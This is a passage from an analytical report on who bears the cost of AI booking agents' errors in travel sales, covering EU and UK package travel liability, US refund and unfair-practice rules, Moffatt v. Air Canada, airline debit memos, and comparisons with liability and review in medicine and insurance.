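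This clause may not cover an agent that misreads "next Friday". The software may be working as its developer intended, and a seller could argue that an agent that is right 99% of the time has no defect. For packages, this argument is mostly irrelevant because the second clause makes a trader that has agreed to arrange the booking liable for errors made during the booking process. Prager reads this as covering errors whether or not they are attributable to the trader, including mistakes by other companies involved in the booking.

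Prager writes that the traveller therefore has to prove an error but not fault, and that the seller can't defend itself by arguing that it was only acting for her or for the hotel. To avoid liability, the seller must prove that an exception applies, though Prager infers this from the article, which doesn't state it. The rule also covers retailers, so a website that sells another company's package is liable for its own agent's booking errors, even if the other company is the organiser.

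The first exception is for errors attributable to the traveller. In Prager's example, a traveller wants the Queens Hotel in Sharm El Sheikh but absent-mindedly asks for the Kings Hotel, and the seller books the Kings. Prager doubts that this is a booking error, because the mistake came before the booking process began. If the traveller typed her request to an AI agent, the seller needs a record of what she typed to use this exception. This gives the seller a reason to keep chat logs that strict liability might otherwise encourage it to delete.

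The second exception is for errors caused by unavoidable and extraordinary circumstances. The seller must show that the circumstances were beyond its control and that no reasonable measure would have avoided the consequences. Prager expects this almost never to work for a defect in the seller's own system, which the seller controls and could have tested. It is slightly more likely to work when another company's system caused the error. Another chapter of the *Collective Commentary* describes the wording as unclear, since it is hard to think of a technical defect that is attributable to the trader but still caused by extraordinary circumstances, and calls the exception "pointless". On either view, the exception would almost never help a seller whose agent booked the wrong month.

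### The UK rule and the 2027 reform

Regulation 28 of *The Package Travel and Linked Travel Arrangements Regulations 2018* (2018) repeats Article 21 almost word for word. The regulation is an implied term of every package travel contract, so a traveller whose booking is wrong can sue for breach of contract.

The EU and UK rules both have a second category, called a linked travel arrangement, which gives travellers weaker protection. In type A, the traveller chooses and pays for each service separately during one visit to a seller's website or shop. In type B, the seller directs her to another company, where she books a second service within 24 hours. Sellers are liable for booking errors in these arrangements but not for how the airline or hotel performs. According to the UK government's 2025 *Government response to 'Package travel – updating the framework 2025' consultation*, consumers often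 believe these arrangements protect them more than they do.

*The Package Travel and Linked Travel Arrangements (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, published by TSO in April 2026, abolish the category of linked travel arrangements for contracts made from 6 April 2027. Type A arrangements become packages, and the rules no longer cover type B. In *Revised Package Travel Regulations mark 'fundamental shift'*, the travel lawyer Rhys Griffiths expects the change to affect booking sites with separate tabs for flights and hotels, airlines that offer hotel rooms after selling the flight, and hotels that sell local tours. He thinks the UK rules will in some respects cover more than the EU's.

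An agent that books a flight, takes payment and then books a hotel in the same conversation seems to fit the new category well, but the law doesn't define a "single visit". In the House of Lords debate on the reform, Lord Sharpe warned that companies could become organisers by accident because of what a customer does during one online session (Hansard, *Package Travel and Linked Travel Arrangements (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, 2026). The government published guidance in October 2026. *Viaggi, stretta del governo Uk sui pacchetti turistici* (Dominici, 2026) reports that the guidance aims to cover cases where a consumer could reasonably assume that the second purchase forms a package with the first. That helps with a ten-minute conversation, but it is less clear what happens when a traveller books a flight on Monday and returns to the same chat on Thursday for a hotel.

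### What changes in the EU in 2029

*Directive (EU) 2026/1024*, published in the Official Journal on 8 May 2026, amends the 2015 directive. Member states must adopt the necessary laws by 29 September 2028 and apply them from 29 March 2029. The amendment abolishes linked travel arrangements because the rules on them had complicated the law without evidence of tangible benefits for travellers. Liability for booking errors will then apply only to packages, and its two exceptions will remain.

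Some bookings that lose this protection will regain it because the definition of a package is also changing. At present, when a traveller books through linked websites, the purchases form a package only if the first trader passes on her name, payment details and email address. Under the new test, any personal data that identify her as the customer, such as a phone number or social media account, will be enough if she makes the second booking within 24 hours of the first one's confirmation. An IP address won't be enough. A flight seller whose agent passes a traveller's phone number to a hotel site could therefore create a package.

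Under another new rule, a seller that invites a traveller to buy a second type of service must warn her that separate purchases won't be a package. If the seller makes the invitation before she agrees to pay for the first service and omits the warning, and she then buys the second service from the same point of sale within 24 hours, the two purchases are a package and the seller is the organiser. A prompt built into the booking process counts as an invitation, but a hotel search that is merely available on the website does not. So an agent that offers to add a hotel must give the warning, and omitting it can make the deployer liable for the whole trip. With the warning, the seller can often avoid that liability in the EU, but in the UK two services booked during one visit will form a package whatever warning the agent gives.

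An organiser still can't avoid its duties by calling itself an intermediary. A seller whose agent combined travel services and sold them therefore probably can't claim that the agent only helped the traveller search. Responsibility is harder to assign when a traveller's own assistant books from several unrelated websites. CMS's *The EU Package Travel Directive is no longer really about package holidays* points out that the reform doesn't directly specify who is responsible when an AI assistant puts a trip together. The law firm expects regulators to look for the trader behind the system, but the assistant's developer may not sell travel.

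Both reforms also help organisers recover money from suppliers, who will have to refund them for cancelled or unperformed services within seven days in the EU and, as Weightmans' *Package travel regulation reforms; a practical guide* explains, within 14 days in the UK. These refunds don't cover agent errors, because the hotel hasn't cancelled anything when an agent books it by mistake. Organisers can therefore pass on more of the losses that checking couldn't have prevented but still bear most of the losses it could have, which is close to what the theory recommends.

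Article 22 also lets organisers seek redress from "any third parties which contributed to the event" that made them pay. This wording is broad enough to include the developer of a faulty agent. But the developer's contract terms may limit such a claim, and Lord Sharpe noted that small organisers struggle to enforce their rights against suppliers abroad.

### A wrong hotel and a wrong flight

Suppose a traveller asks a seller's AI agent for a flight to Sharm El Sheikh and a week at the Queens Hotel, and the agent books the flight and the Kings Hotel. If the contract names the Queens, the organiser must move her there or compensate her under Article 13. If the agent also put the Kings into the contract, the seller is liable for the error under Article 21. Liability in both cases is the same whether or not an employee approved the booking. At a 1% error rate, the full check costs the seller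 least.

The result is less certain if the traveller asked for "the nice hotel by the old harbour" and two hotels fit that description. She would first have to prove that the agent made an error, and an ambiguous request doesn't prove one. The directive doesn't state who bears the loss from such a request. A seller that expects to win these disputes has less reason to have its agent ask which hotel she meant, even though asking takes almost no effort.

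The directive doesn't cover the July ticket because a flight bought alone is a single service. Its clause on technical defects doesn't mention packages, but the directive applies only to packages and, until the reform, to linked travel arrangements. The traveller has to rely on her contract, general consumer law or a negligence claim. If she had also bought a hotel room in the same basket, the seller would have been liable to her for misreading the date.

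This difference also makes it harder for the seller to decide what to check. From April 2027, a UK seller won't know when it sells a flight whether the customer will add a hotel a few minutes later and turn the purchase into a package. Suppose 40% of customers do, and the seller would owe nothing for errors on the other flights. The full check would save the seller an average of $0.96 per flight in compensation but cost $1.50, so the seller would not do it when it sells the flight. It would do better to wait until the customer's visit ends and check only the packages, provided it can delay issuing the ticket or cancel it free of charge.

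### Approval on a confirmation screen

In the third case, the traveller asks for a flight to Rome and a hotel there from 12 June. The agent prepares a trip from 12 July, and she clicks "confirm" on a screen that shows the July date. Is the error now attributable to her?

The seller can argue that the screen the traveller approved is her real request and the agent's draft was only a suggestion, so she is like the traveller who asked for the Kings Hotel. This is fairly convincing if she asked for "a week in Rome this summer" and chose from the dates on offer. It is much less convincing if she gave the right date at the start, because then the agent made the error and she only failed to catch it. The test in Article 21 is whether the error is attributable to the traveller, not whether she could have stopped it.

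The directive's other provisions also favour the traveller. Article 23 prevents her from waiving her rights, so a checkbox making her accept responsibility for any errors would have no effect. A statement that the details are correct isn't a waiver, but the seller would be using it for much the same purpose. Article 27 applies some of the EU's general consumer rules to packages, including the rule that an online customer must explicitly acknowledge that an order obliges her to pay. Every online package sale therefore involves some click by the traveller. If a click were enough to make the error hers, Article 21 would give online customers little protection.

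Courts could treat her approval in three ways. Suppose, as before, that reading the confirmation takes $0.20 worth of her time and catches a quarter of the errors that reach her.

| How courts treat her approval | Seller's full check | Seller's cost per booking | Traveller's cost per booking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence for the seller | Yes | $3.10 | $0 | $3.10 |
| A defence only if she read carelessly | Yes | $2.70 | $0.20 | $2.90 |
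| A complete defence | No | $0 | $3.20 | $3.20 |

If the customer's approval is a complete defence, the seller gains by moving review from an employee to the customer. The seller saves $3.10 per booking compared with having no defence, but the total cost rises by $0.10 because the customer catches far fewer errors than the employee would.

The middle rule has the lowest total cost, but it requires a court to decide how carefully the traveller read. Her approval is weak evidence of carelessness, because even careful travellers would confirm three-quarters of the errors that reached them. Hindsight bias may make this hard for a judge to believe, and the rule would then work much like a complete defence. One way to limit this would be to accept the defence only if the screen showed her original request next to the booking, since otherwise she had to compare the July date with her memory of what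 she had typed.

### If the organiser becomes insolvent

EU and UK law also require organisers to arrange security, such as insurance or a guarantee, that refunds travellers if the organiser becomes insolvent. If the package includes the return journey, the security must also pay to bring them home. From 2029, the EU rules will make clear that this security covers refunds already due before the organiser failed. It must be large enough for the necessary refunds even at the time of year when the organiser holds the most customer money. Travellers should normally receive their refunds within six months of submitting their documents.

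The security covers only what travellers paid. If a faulty update makes an agent book thousands of trips for the wrong month and this bankrupts the seller, a traveller who lost three times the price of her trip would get back at most a third of her loss. Requiring security also does little by itself to make a seller with few assets check its agent's work. As with compulsory liability insurance, the effect on care depends on whether the company providing the security can observe how carefully the seller checks.

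In the UK, the ATOL scheme protects packages that include a flight. Olivari (2026) reports in *Uk, dall'aprile 2027 cambiano le regole sui pacchetti turistici* that it is still unclear whether ATOL will cover the new kind of package made from separate bookings. The seller will need some form of security either way.

### Effects on checking and on what sellers offer

In theory, these rules should make a seller check its agent's package bookings whenever the check is worth its cost, and give employees the bookings that the agent handles badly. An employee's quick click to approve a booking has almost no legal value under Article 21. Evidence of careful review could still help in a few cases with large losses, because a contractual limit on compensation doesn't apply to losses caused by negligence. If the contract limits compensation to three times the package price, and a $1,000 package goes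 wrong and costs the traveller $5,000, this evidence might reduce what the seller owes to $3,000. The limit applies to claims under Article 13, but it is less clear whether it covers booking errors under Article 21.

The prediction about checking also depends on travellers recovering more than 62.5% of their losses. From 2029, EU organisers will have to acknowledge most complaints within seven days and give a reasoned reply within 60. Unless they fully accept the complaint, they must also tell the traveller how to take it to a dispute resolution body. These duties make it easier to claim, but they don't help a traveller who never notices the error.

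A seller can also respond by no longer selling packages. With the full check, errors and review cost it $3.10 per package. If it can sell the same flight and hotel as separate bookings and owe nothing for errors, it saves the $3.10 and leaves the traveller with an expected loss of $4.00. Travellers might demand a lower price if they understood this, but the UK consultation suggests that many overestimate their protection. The UK reform makes this tactic harder within a single visit. The EU reform still allows it if the seller gives the warning, which a traveller who is about to pay may not notice much.

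Package travel law does not cover packages that a company buys under a general agreement with a business travel agency. This exclusion fits the theory, because the case for strict liability is weaker for business travel than for family holidays.

Some evidence suggests that package liability affects what companies sell. In the UK consultation, accommodation providers objected to being liable for services that other businesses perform, and said that this and the cost of insurance kept them from offering extras such as a voucher for a local restaurant. In a survey by the Tourism Alliance, an industry body, 74% of businesses said they would develop new products if the rules no longer applied to them. The question was hypothetical, and these businesses would benefit from the exemption. Their answers also concern all UK package duties, of which liability for booking errors is a small part. The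 government decided against the exemption.

The consultation had no question about how carefully sellers check their bookings, so it can't show whether Article 21 or regulation 28 improves care. The UK reform could be used to test this. From 6 April 2027, many separate bookings of flights and hotels will count as packages in the UK, while flights sold alone will stay outside the rules and the EU won't change its own rules until 2029. A seller that operates in both places could record how many of each kind of booking its employees review, and how many planted errors they catch, before and after that date. If liability makes sellers more careful, review should increase for the UK bookings that become packages and stay about the same for the others.

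## Refunds, misstatements and debit memos: travel sellers in the United States and Canada

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's liability for booking errors. A federal rule requires some travel agencies to refund the fare when an airline cancels a flight, and airlines bill agencies for certain mistakes in the tickets they issue. In Canada, a tribunal has made an airline pay for a false statement by its chatbot. Possibly none of these applies to the traveller with the July ticket, because her flight will operate as planned, the airline has received the right fare, and the agent may never have told her anything false.

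### Refunds for flights that airlines cancel

In April 2024 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) made travel agencies responsible for some refunds on flights to, from or within the United States. An agency must pay the refund if it is the merchant of record, the airline cancels the flight or changes it significantly (for example, a domestic flight arrives at least three hours late), and the traveller turns down any other flight or voucher offered. The current text, eCFR's *Unfair and deceptive practices of ticket agents*, gives the agency seven business days to refund a credit card payment, starting when the airline confirms that the traveller is eligible. For other payments, the agency has 20 calendar days from when the refund becomes due. Agencies had to comply by 28 October 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Refunds and Other Consumer Protections II* (2024).

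The department chose the merchant of record to pay refunds because travellers can find its name on their card statements. During the pandemic, many had complained that agencies and airlines sent them back and forth, and they couldn't tell which company had their money. The department considered requiring the company that held the money to pay, but thought travellers still wouldn't know which company that was.

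Travel agencies object that they no longer have the money when a refund is due. ASTA's president says in *The American Society of Travel Advisors Is Disappointed* (2024) that agencies pass the payment on to the airline immediately, even when they are the merchant of record. Agencies also told the department that the money usually takes much longer than seven days to come back through settlement systems. An advisory committee suggested giving airlines seven days to return the money and small agencies 14 days to refund the traveller. The department replied that a separate consumer credit regulation sets the seven-day limit for credit cards. It also expected agencies to owe few such refunds outside a massive disruption, because they had said they were the merchant of record in fewer than 10% of transactions.

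Congress then passed a law that partly met the objection. Under the amended rule in the Federal Register (2024), an airline must tell the travel agency "without delay" whether a traveller is eligible and must "promptly transfer" the money, but the rule sets no number of days for either. On 31 August 2026, Senator Rick Scott (2026) asked the transportation secretary to set a firm deadline for airlines, or to let agencies wait to pay refunds until the money arrives. A House bill, the Flight Refund Fairness Act, would give the airline seven days to pay the agency and the agency seven more to pay its client, according to ASTA.

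The U.S. Department of Transportation is working on a third refund rule that would, among other things, reconsider what counts as a cancellation. Its *Airline Refunds and Other Consumer Protections* (2025) set a target of February 2026 for the proposal, but the department had not published one by mid-July, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026). The department has paused enforcement until July 2027 for flights whose only change is a new number. None of this changes a travel agency's duty to refund travellers before it gets the money back.

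### What the refund duty changes

Checking bookings doesn't prevent cancellations, so the refund duty gives a travel seller no reason to do the full check. The duty can affect how many flights the seller offers (its activity level) and whether the seller or the airline charges the traveller's card.

The duty costs a seller little in a normal month. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of a seller's bookings lead to such a refund, the average fare is $500 and the airline takes 30 days longer than the seller to pay. If the seller borrows at 12% a year, each refund costs it about $5 in interest, or $0.10 per booking. A storm is more dangerous for a small agency, which may go bankrupt before the airlines pay it back. If it has sold 500 tickets for future flights at the same average fare and airlines cancel a fifth of them, it has to find $50,000 within days.

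Hundreds of small agencies warned the department that many might stop selling air tickets. It is unclear whether any did, or whether agencies have arranged for airlines to charge travellers' cards instead. Scott's letter, written almost two years after the duty began, says agencies are "often" the merchant of record, which suggests that many have not changed. But the letter gives no figures, and "often" is hard to reconcile with the agencies' own estimate of fewer than 10%. Travel Weekly's *Lawmakers petition DOT repeal merchant refund rule* explains that an agency becomes the merchant of record by buying seats in bulk and reselling them at a higher price. An agency that earns $20 this way won't give it up to save $0.10 in interest, though one short of cash might.

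If agencies did stop charging travellers' cards, chargebacks for wrong tickets would fall on the airline. Agencies might then check their bookings less, unless the airline billed them for the losses.

The duty gives sellers more reason to review refunds than bookings, particularly when an AI agent decides which refunds to pay. If the agent refunds a traveller who has already accepted another flight, the seller loses the money, but if it refuses an eligible traveller, the traveller loses the money and the seller may gain. A seller concerned only with its own costs will therefore have employees check the refunds the agent proposes to pay but not those it proposes to refuse. The deadline of seven business days leaves plenty of time to check both.

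Travellers already have trouble getting refunds from agencies, even when the agency doesn't blame an AI. *Your airline refunded your ticket. But where's your money?* (Elliott, 2026) describes an Arizona woman who cancelled a trip after a death in the family. American Airlines sent about $535 per ticket to the online agency that had sold the tickets, and three weeks later the agency still had the money. Elliott, a consumer advocate, suspects that this is the start of a trend, but only one of the three recent cases in the article clearly involves an agency keeping an airline's refund. The federal refund duty may not help the woman, because it covers flights that the airline cancels or changes, and she cancelled the trip herself.

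### A chatbot's false statement: Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The answer linked to a page on bereavement travel that said the airline did not accept applications after the trip.

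An employee told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two one-way tickets at the ordinary fare and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt said they had not accepted.

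Air Canada told the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information there. The airline also relied on its contract terms but didn't produce them.

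Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This claim requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance by the customer and a resulting loss. The damages were C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare, including taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

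The decision has limited weight as precedent. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on companies' liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance. Hedley (2024), in a post to a private law mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, describes it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expects many similar disputes.

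### The care that the tribunal expected

Rivers required the airline to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but did not explain what care would have been enough. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the decision mentions no evidence of testing. Rivers seems to have inferred carelessness mainly from the contradiction between the chatbot's answer and the web page. If other courts reason this way, a customer who can show a false answer will nearly have won, and the rule will work much like strict liability. A company that could show how it had tested its chatbot might do better.

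Having an employee approve every answer would probably have prevented the mistake, but it would have removed most of the reason for using a chatbot. It would have been cheaper to ask the chatbot common questions before launch and compare its answers with the airline's published policies. If testing one topic took half an hour and cost C$15, it would be worthwhile if it had at least a 2.3% chance of preventing a loss like Moffatt's. Testing 200 topics would cost C$3,000 and would need to prevent five such losses to recover that cost.

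This kind of review is easier for a court to assess than an employee's approval of a booking. The company can show the questions, the answers and the policies it compared them with, and an expert can repeat the test. The test is less reliable for a chatbot that writes a new answer each time, because a correct answer in the test doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the next customer. Sampling real conversations would help the company find such errors. Acting on complaints also matters, because a company that knows about a false answer and doesn't correct it will struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

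The tribunal also rejected Air Canada's argument that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on its website. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. A travel seller therefore can't count on a link to the correct terms to protect it. A confirmation screen is somewhat different, because the traveller has good reason to read a description of her own purchase.

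The chatbot only gave Moffatt advice, and Moffatt bought the flights they wanted, so the tickets were not an agent error. But an AI agent that makes bookings also tells travellers what it has booked. Suppose a traveller wants to fly on 12 June, and the agent buys a ticket for 12 July but tells her it is for 12 June. If it had told her the true date, she could have bought the right ticket at once for the original fare, but by the time she finds out, the fare has tripled. The false statement causes two-thirds of her loss, and the wrong booking causes the rest. At a 1% error rate, the full check saves the seller money if the seller has to pay more than 62.5% of the loss from every error, so it would barely save money if that share were two-thirds. If the agent correctly tells her that the ticket is for July and she doesn't notice the mistake, a claim for misrepresentation won't help her.

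### How airlines charge agencies for errors

Airlines have a much simpler way to recover money from travel agencies: the agency debit memo, a bill for a mistake in a ticket. The agency may have used a fare whose conditions the trip didn't meet, left out a tax, claimed too much commission or miscalculated a refund. Some airlines also charge for duplicate bookings that keep seats from other customers. Agencies normally pay airlines through a shared settlement system, run by the Airlines Reporting Corporation in the United States and by IATA, the airlines' trade association, in many other countries. The airline can usually collect the money it bills through the same system, though the agency can dispute the memo.

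Debit memos are probably the closest existing thing to a charge for each booking error. The airline looks for errors itself, so the agency's costs don't depend on whether a traveller notices a mistake or has time to claim. The airline also doesn't need to prove that the agency was careless. For both reasons, the agency's payments match its errors more closely than they would under lawsuits over lost fares.

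Agencies can respond by running software that checks each booking against the fare rules before they issue the ticket, and by having employees review the doubtful cases. Suppose an AI agent uses the wrong fare in 1% of bookings and the average memo is $150, so the agency expects to pay $1.50 per booking in memos. Software that costs $0.10 per booking and catches 80% of these errors would reduce that to $0.30. Having an employee check every fare as well, at $1.50 per booking, would then cost more than it could save. In this example, charging the agency for errors gives it a reason to use the software but leads to very little human oversight.

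The software wouldn't stop the July ticket, because the fare is valid for the date the agent booked. The airline has no reason to send a memo, and if the seller is not liable to the traveller either, the seller's only financial reason to look for such errors is its reputation. It would then spend $0.10 to save $1.20 in memos but not $1.50 to prevent $2.40 of travellers' losses. If it does employ reviewers, it has reason to tell them to prioritise the fare rules over the traveller's dates.

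A debit memo can also be larger than the loss to society. When an agency undercharges a traveller by $150, the airline loses $150 but the traveller gains it. The loss to society may be only the time the airline and the agency spend sorting out the mistake. An agency billed for the full $150 may therefore pay for checks that cost more than the loss to society they prevent. The airline also writes the fare rules, finds the errors and sends the bill, while the agency needs the airline's permission to sell its tickets. An agency may pay a doubtful memo because disputing it could put that permission at risk.

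A large corporate client could use the same method for errors that matter to its travellers. Suppose a company makes 5,000 bookings a year and its contract requires the travel seller to pay $400 per agent error. At a 1% error rate, the seller would owe $20,000 without review and $8,000 with the full check. The check would cost $7,500 and save $12,000, so the seller would do it. To find errors, the company would have to compare its employees' requests with their bookings, as airlines compare tickets with fare rules.

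### What US law leaves open

A traveller whose agent books the wrong month has three main options in the United States: a negligence claim, an unfair-practice complaint and a claim under her contract.

Under state law, American travel agencies generally owe their customers reasonable care in making bookings. They usually aren't liable for what an airline or hotel does wrong, as long as they have told the customer which company will provide the service. Booking the wrong date is the agency's own mistake, so the traveller has a plausible claim if she can show that the agency was careless. If an online seller's AI agent interprets her request and chooses the flight, the seller has a weaker argument that it only provides a website where travellers choose their own flights.

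The meaning of reasonable care for such an agent remains uncertain. A human travel agent who types July instead of June has made an obvious slip, but an AI agent's error may show only that the seller uses a system that errs 1% of the time. A court would have to decide whether the seller should have used a better system, checked the booking or given it to an employee. Some states also restrict negligence claims between parties to a contract when the loss is purely financial, so the traveller may have to rely on the contract instead.

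US federal rules on unfair practices apply to travel agencies of any size. The *eCFR* forbids them to misrepresent a flight's departure time or fare, or to sell a seat on a specified flight without a binding commitment from the airline. An AI agent that books a July flight but tells the customer it is in June could violate the ban on misrepresenting departure times. The list of prohibited practices does not include a wrong booking by itself.

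The transportation department can also treat other practices as unfair if they cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. When applied to review, the last part of this test resembles the accident model. The savings from dropping the full check outweigh the harm at a 0.5% error rate but not at 1%. The seller could still argue that travellers can avoid the harm by reading their confirmations, although this would reveal only a quarter of the errors in the running example.

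Even if the practice is unfair, travellers can't sue for their money under the department's refund rule, Elliott explains, and the wider ban on unfair practices also relies on the government to act. Under the statute in OpenJurist's *49 USC 41712*, the transportation secretary may investigate on the department's own initiative or after a complaint from an airline or ticket agent. Enforcement may also become milder, because in January 2026 the department proposed to warn companies before seeking penalties, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Aims to Ease Enforcement of Airline Consumer Protection Rules* (2026). A seller that expects a warning first has little reason to pay for review until it receives one.

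A traveller who notices the mistake quickly may have less protection with an agency than with an airline. Elliott notes that the 24-hour free cancellation period applies to airlines but not to tickets from online agencies. If the traveller had bought the July ticket from the airline and spotted the wrong date that evening, she could probably have cancelled it without charge, but with an online agency this would depend on its terms. A seller that offers the same 24 hours gives travellers more reason to read their confirmations and gives its own employees time to correct errors after the AI agent has booked.

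How much the seller pays therefore often depends on the contract. It may limit compensation to the fare or to the seller's fee, and courts may enforce that limit unless a statute or their rules on unfair terms prevent it. The table shows how a limit changes the value of the full check for a seller that is liable for breach of contract. It assumes that an error costs the traveller $400, a third of which is the fare, and that the seller's fee is $30.

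| What the traveller can recover | Damages the full check saves per booking at a 1% error rate | Error rate above which the full check saves the seller money |
|---|---|---|
| Her whole loss | $2.40 | 0.625% |
| The fare only | $0.80 | 1.9% |
| The seller's fee only | $0.18 | 8.3% |
| Nothing | $0 | None |

If the contract limits damages to the $30 fee, the agent would have to get about one booking in 12 wrong before liability alone gave the seller enough reason to check them all.

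## How people responded to liability and review duties in medicine, insurance, lending and payments

In theory, a travel seller will check its AI agent's bookings if it owes the whole loss from a wrong ticket, but not if it owes only $30. There is little direct evidence on whether deployers of AI agents behave this way. Doctors, health insurers, mortgage companies and banks have faced similar rules for longer, and their responses give some idea of what to expect.

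### Defensive medicine

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. American malpractice law is based on negligence, but doctors can't be sure what care a court will consider reasonable. In Calfee and Craswell's model, this kind of uncertainty can lead people to take too much care.

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied all elderly patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Some states reformed their malpractice laws during those years, and the reforms that directly reduced liability pressure lowered spending on these patients by 5% to 9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications.

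Active-duty members of the US military can't sue over negligent care at military hospitals, but their dependents can, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared these groups and also used base hospital closures, which changed where patients went for care. They found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits reduces inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the difference came from fewer diagnostic tests, according to the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*.

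Diagnostic tests are the part of medicine most like checking an agent's bookings, because they look for a problem instead of fixing one. Both studies therefore suggest that liability can lead to extra checking that finds little. But a small benefit would be hard to detect. If, to use invented figures, a hospital stay costs $10,000 and society values preventing a death at $10 million, a 5% saving is $500 per patient, and one extra death in every 20,000 patients would cancel it. Among people with serious heart disease, many of whom die anyway, a difference that small could easily go unnoticed.

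A doctor also has less reason than a travel seller to limit checking. The patient's insurer or the government usually pays for an extra scan, and the hospital may profit from it, whereas the seller pays its own reviewers. The seller is more likely to overuse checks that cost it nothing, such as making the traveller click through several confirmation screens, than to overuse paid review.

Doctors respond to liability even though malpractice insurance usually pays the damages, perhaps partly because lawsuits are unpleasant. *How Liability Law Affects Medical Productivity* (Kessler and McClellan, 2002) found that policies that reduce the time and conflict involved in defending a claim can substantially reduce defensive practices. A company with thousands of customers probably won't fear a $400 claim in the same way. Most of a doctor's care doesn't depend on the threat of a lawsuit, since spending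 on the military patients who couldn't sue was only about 5% lower. An online travel seller's reviewers may not have comparable professional standards to keep them careful.

Malpractice liability may also discourage doctors from providing risky services, which lowers spending, according to the Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*. The 5% is therefore a net figure. Liability might increase spending on tests by more than that while reducing the number of risky procedures. A seller that gives difficult trips to employees instead of its AI agent is making a similar choice.

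### Radiologists who disagree with an AI

Radiologists increasingly use AI to help read scans. In a study, more than 1,300 mock jurors considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Michael Bernstein, who led the study, warned that this could leave radiologists in a worse legal position than if they had used no AI.

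*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* later tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects the verdict. The 282 participants read about a patient with a brain bleed. An AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, but 74.7% of participants sided with the patient after the single reading and only 52.9% after the double reading.

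The second reading protected the radiologist without catching anything. If courts treated the travel seller the same way, a second look that found no errors would reduce its expected damages from $2.99 to $2.11 per booking at a 1% error rate, so the seller would gain by paying up to $0.87 for it. In a real hospital, a reading without the AI might also catch some errors, although deciding first didn't improve physicians' accuracy in the heart-sound experiment.

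Even the double reading was a weak defence, since 52.9% of participants rejected it. If courts rejected the seller's $0.25 click that often but always accepted the full check, the click would cost the seller $2.26 per booking and the full check $1.50. If courts couldn't tell the two apart and rejected both at that rate, the full check would cost $2.35, slightly more than the click. These comparisons are rough, because each participant read one written story and judged it alone, while real jurors hear experts and discuss the case.

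People other than jurors also treat agreement with an AI as a sign of care. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians a story about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. They varied whether the AI had recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor had followed its advice. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts usually leave the decision to a jury.

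The table shows how reasonable the American participants considered the doctor's decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended another dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support added 0.42 points for either dose. The German physicians also judged it more reasonable to accept the AI's advice to give the standard dose (6.03) than to reject it (5.31). When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, all three groups judged accepting and rejecting its advice about equally reasonable.

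These results give a doctor an incentive to follow the AI when it recommends standard care, and to record an independent opinion before disagreeing with it. The first incentive may weaken human oversight, because a reviewer is useful only when willing to overrule the AI. Similarly, an employee who approves the July ticket can say that the agent chose it, but one who changes the date to June is clearly at fault if the traveller did want July.

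Information about an AI's accuracy can reduce the legal risk of disagreeing with it. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that mock jurors judged radiologists less harshly when the jurors knew the AI's error rates. This gives hospitals some reason to measure those rates, but a travel seller that lets its agent book without review has less reason to do so, since a traveller could use the figures against it.

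### Cigna's batch denials

Some laws require a review without making the reviewer's employer pay for all the harm from a poor one. California requires health insurers to give each claim a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". The insurer Cigna uses software called PxDx to compare a patient's procedure with the diagnosis. According to AIS Health's *News Briefs* (2023), the news organisation ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

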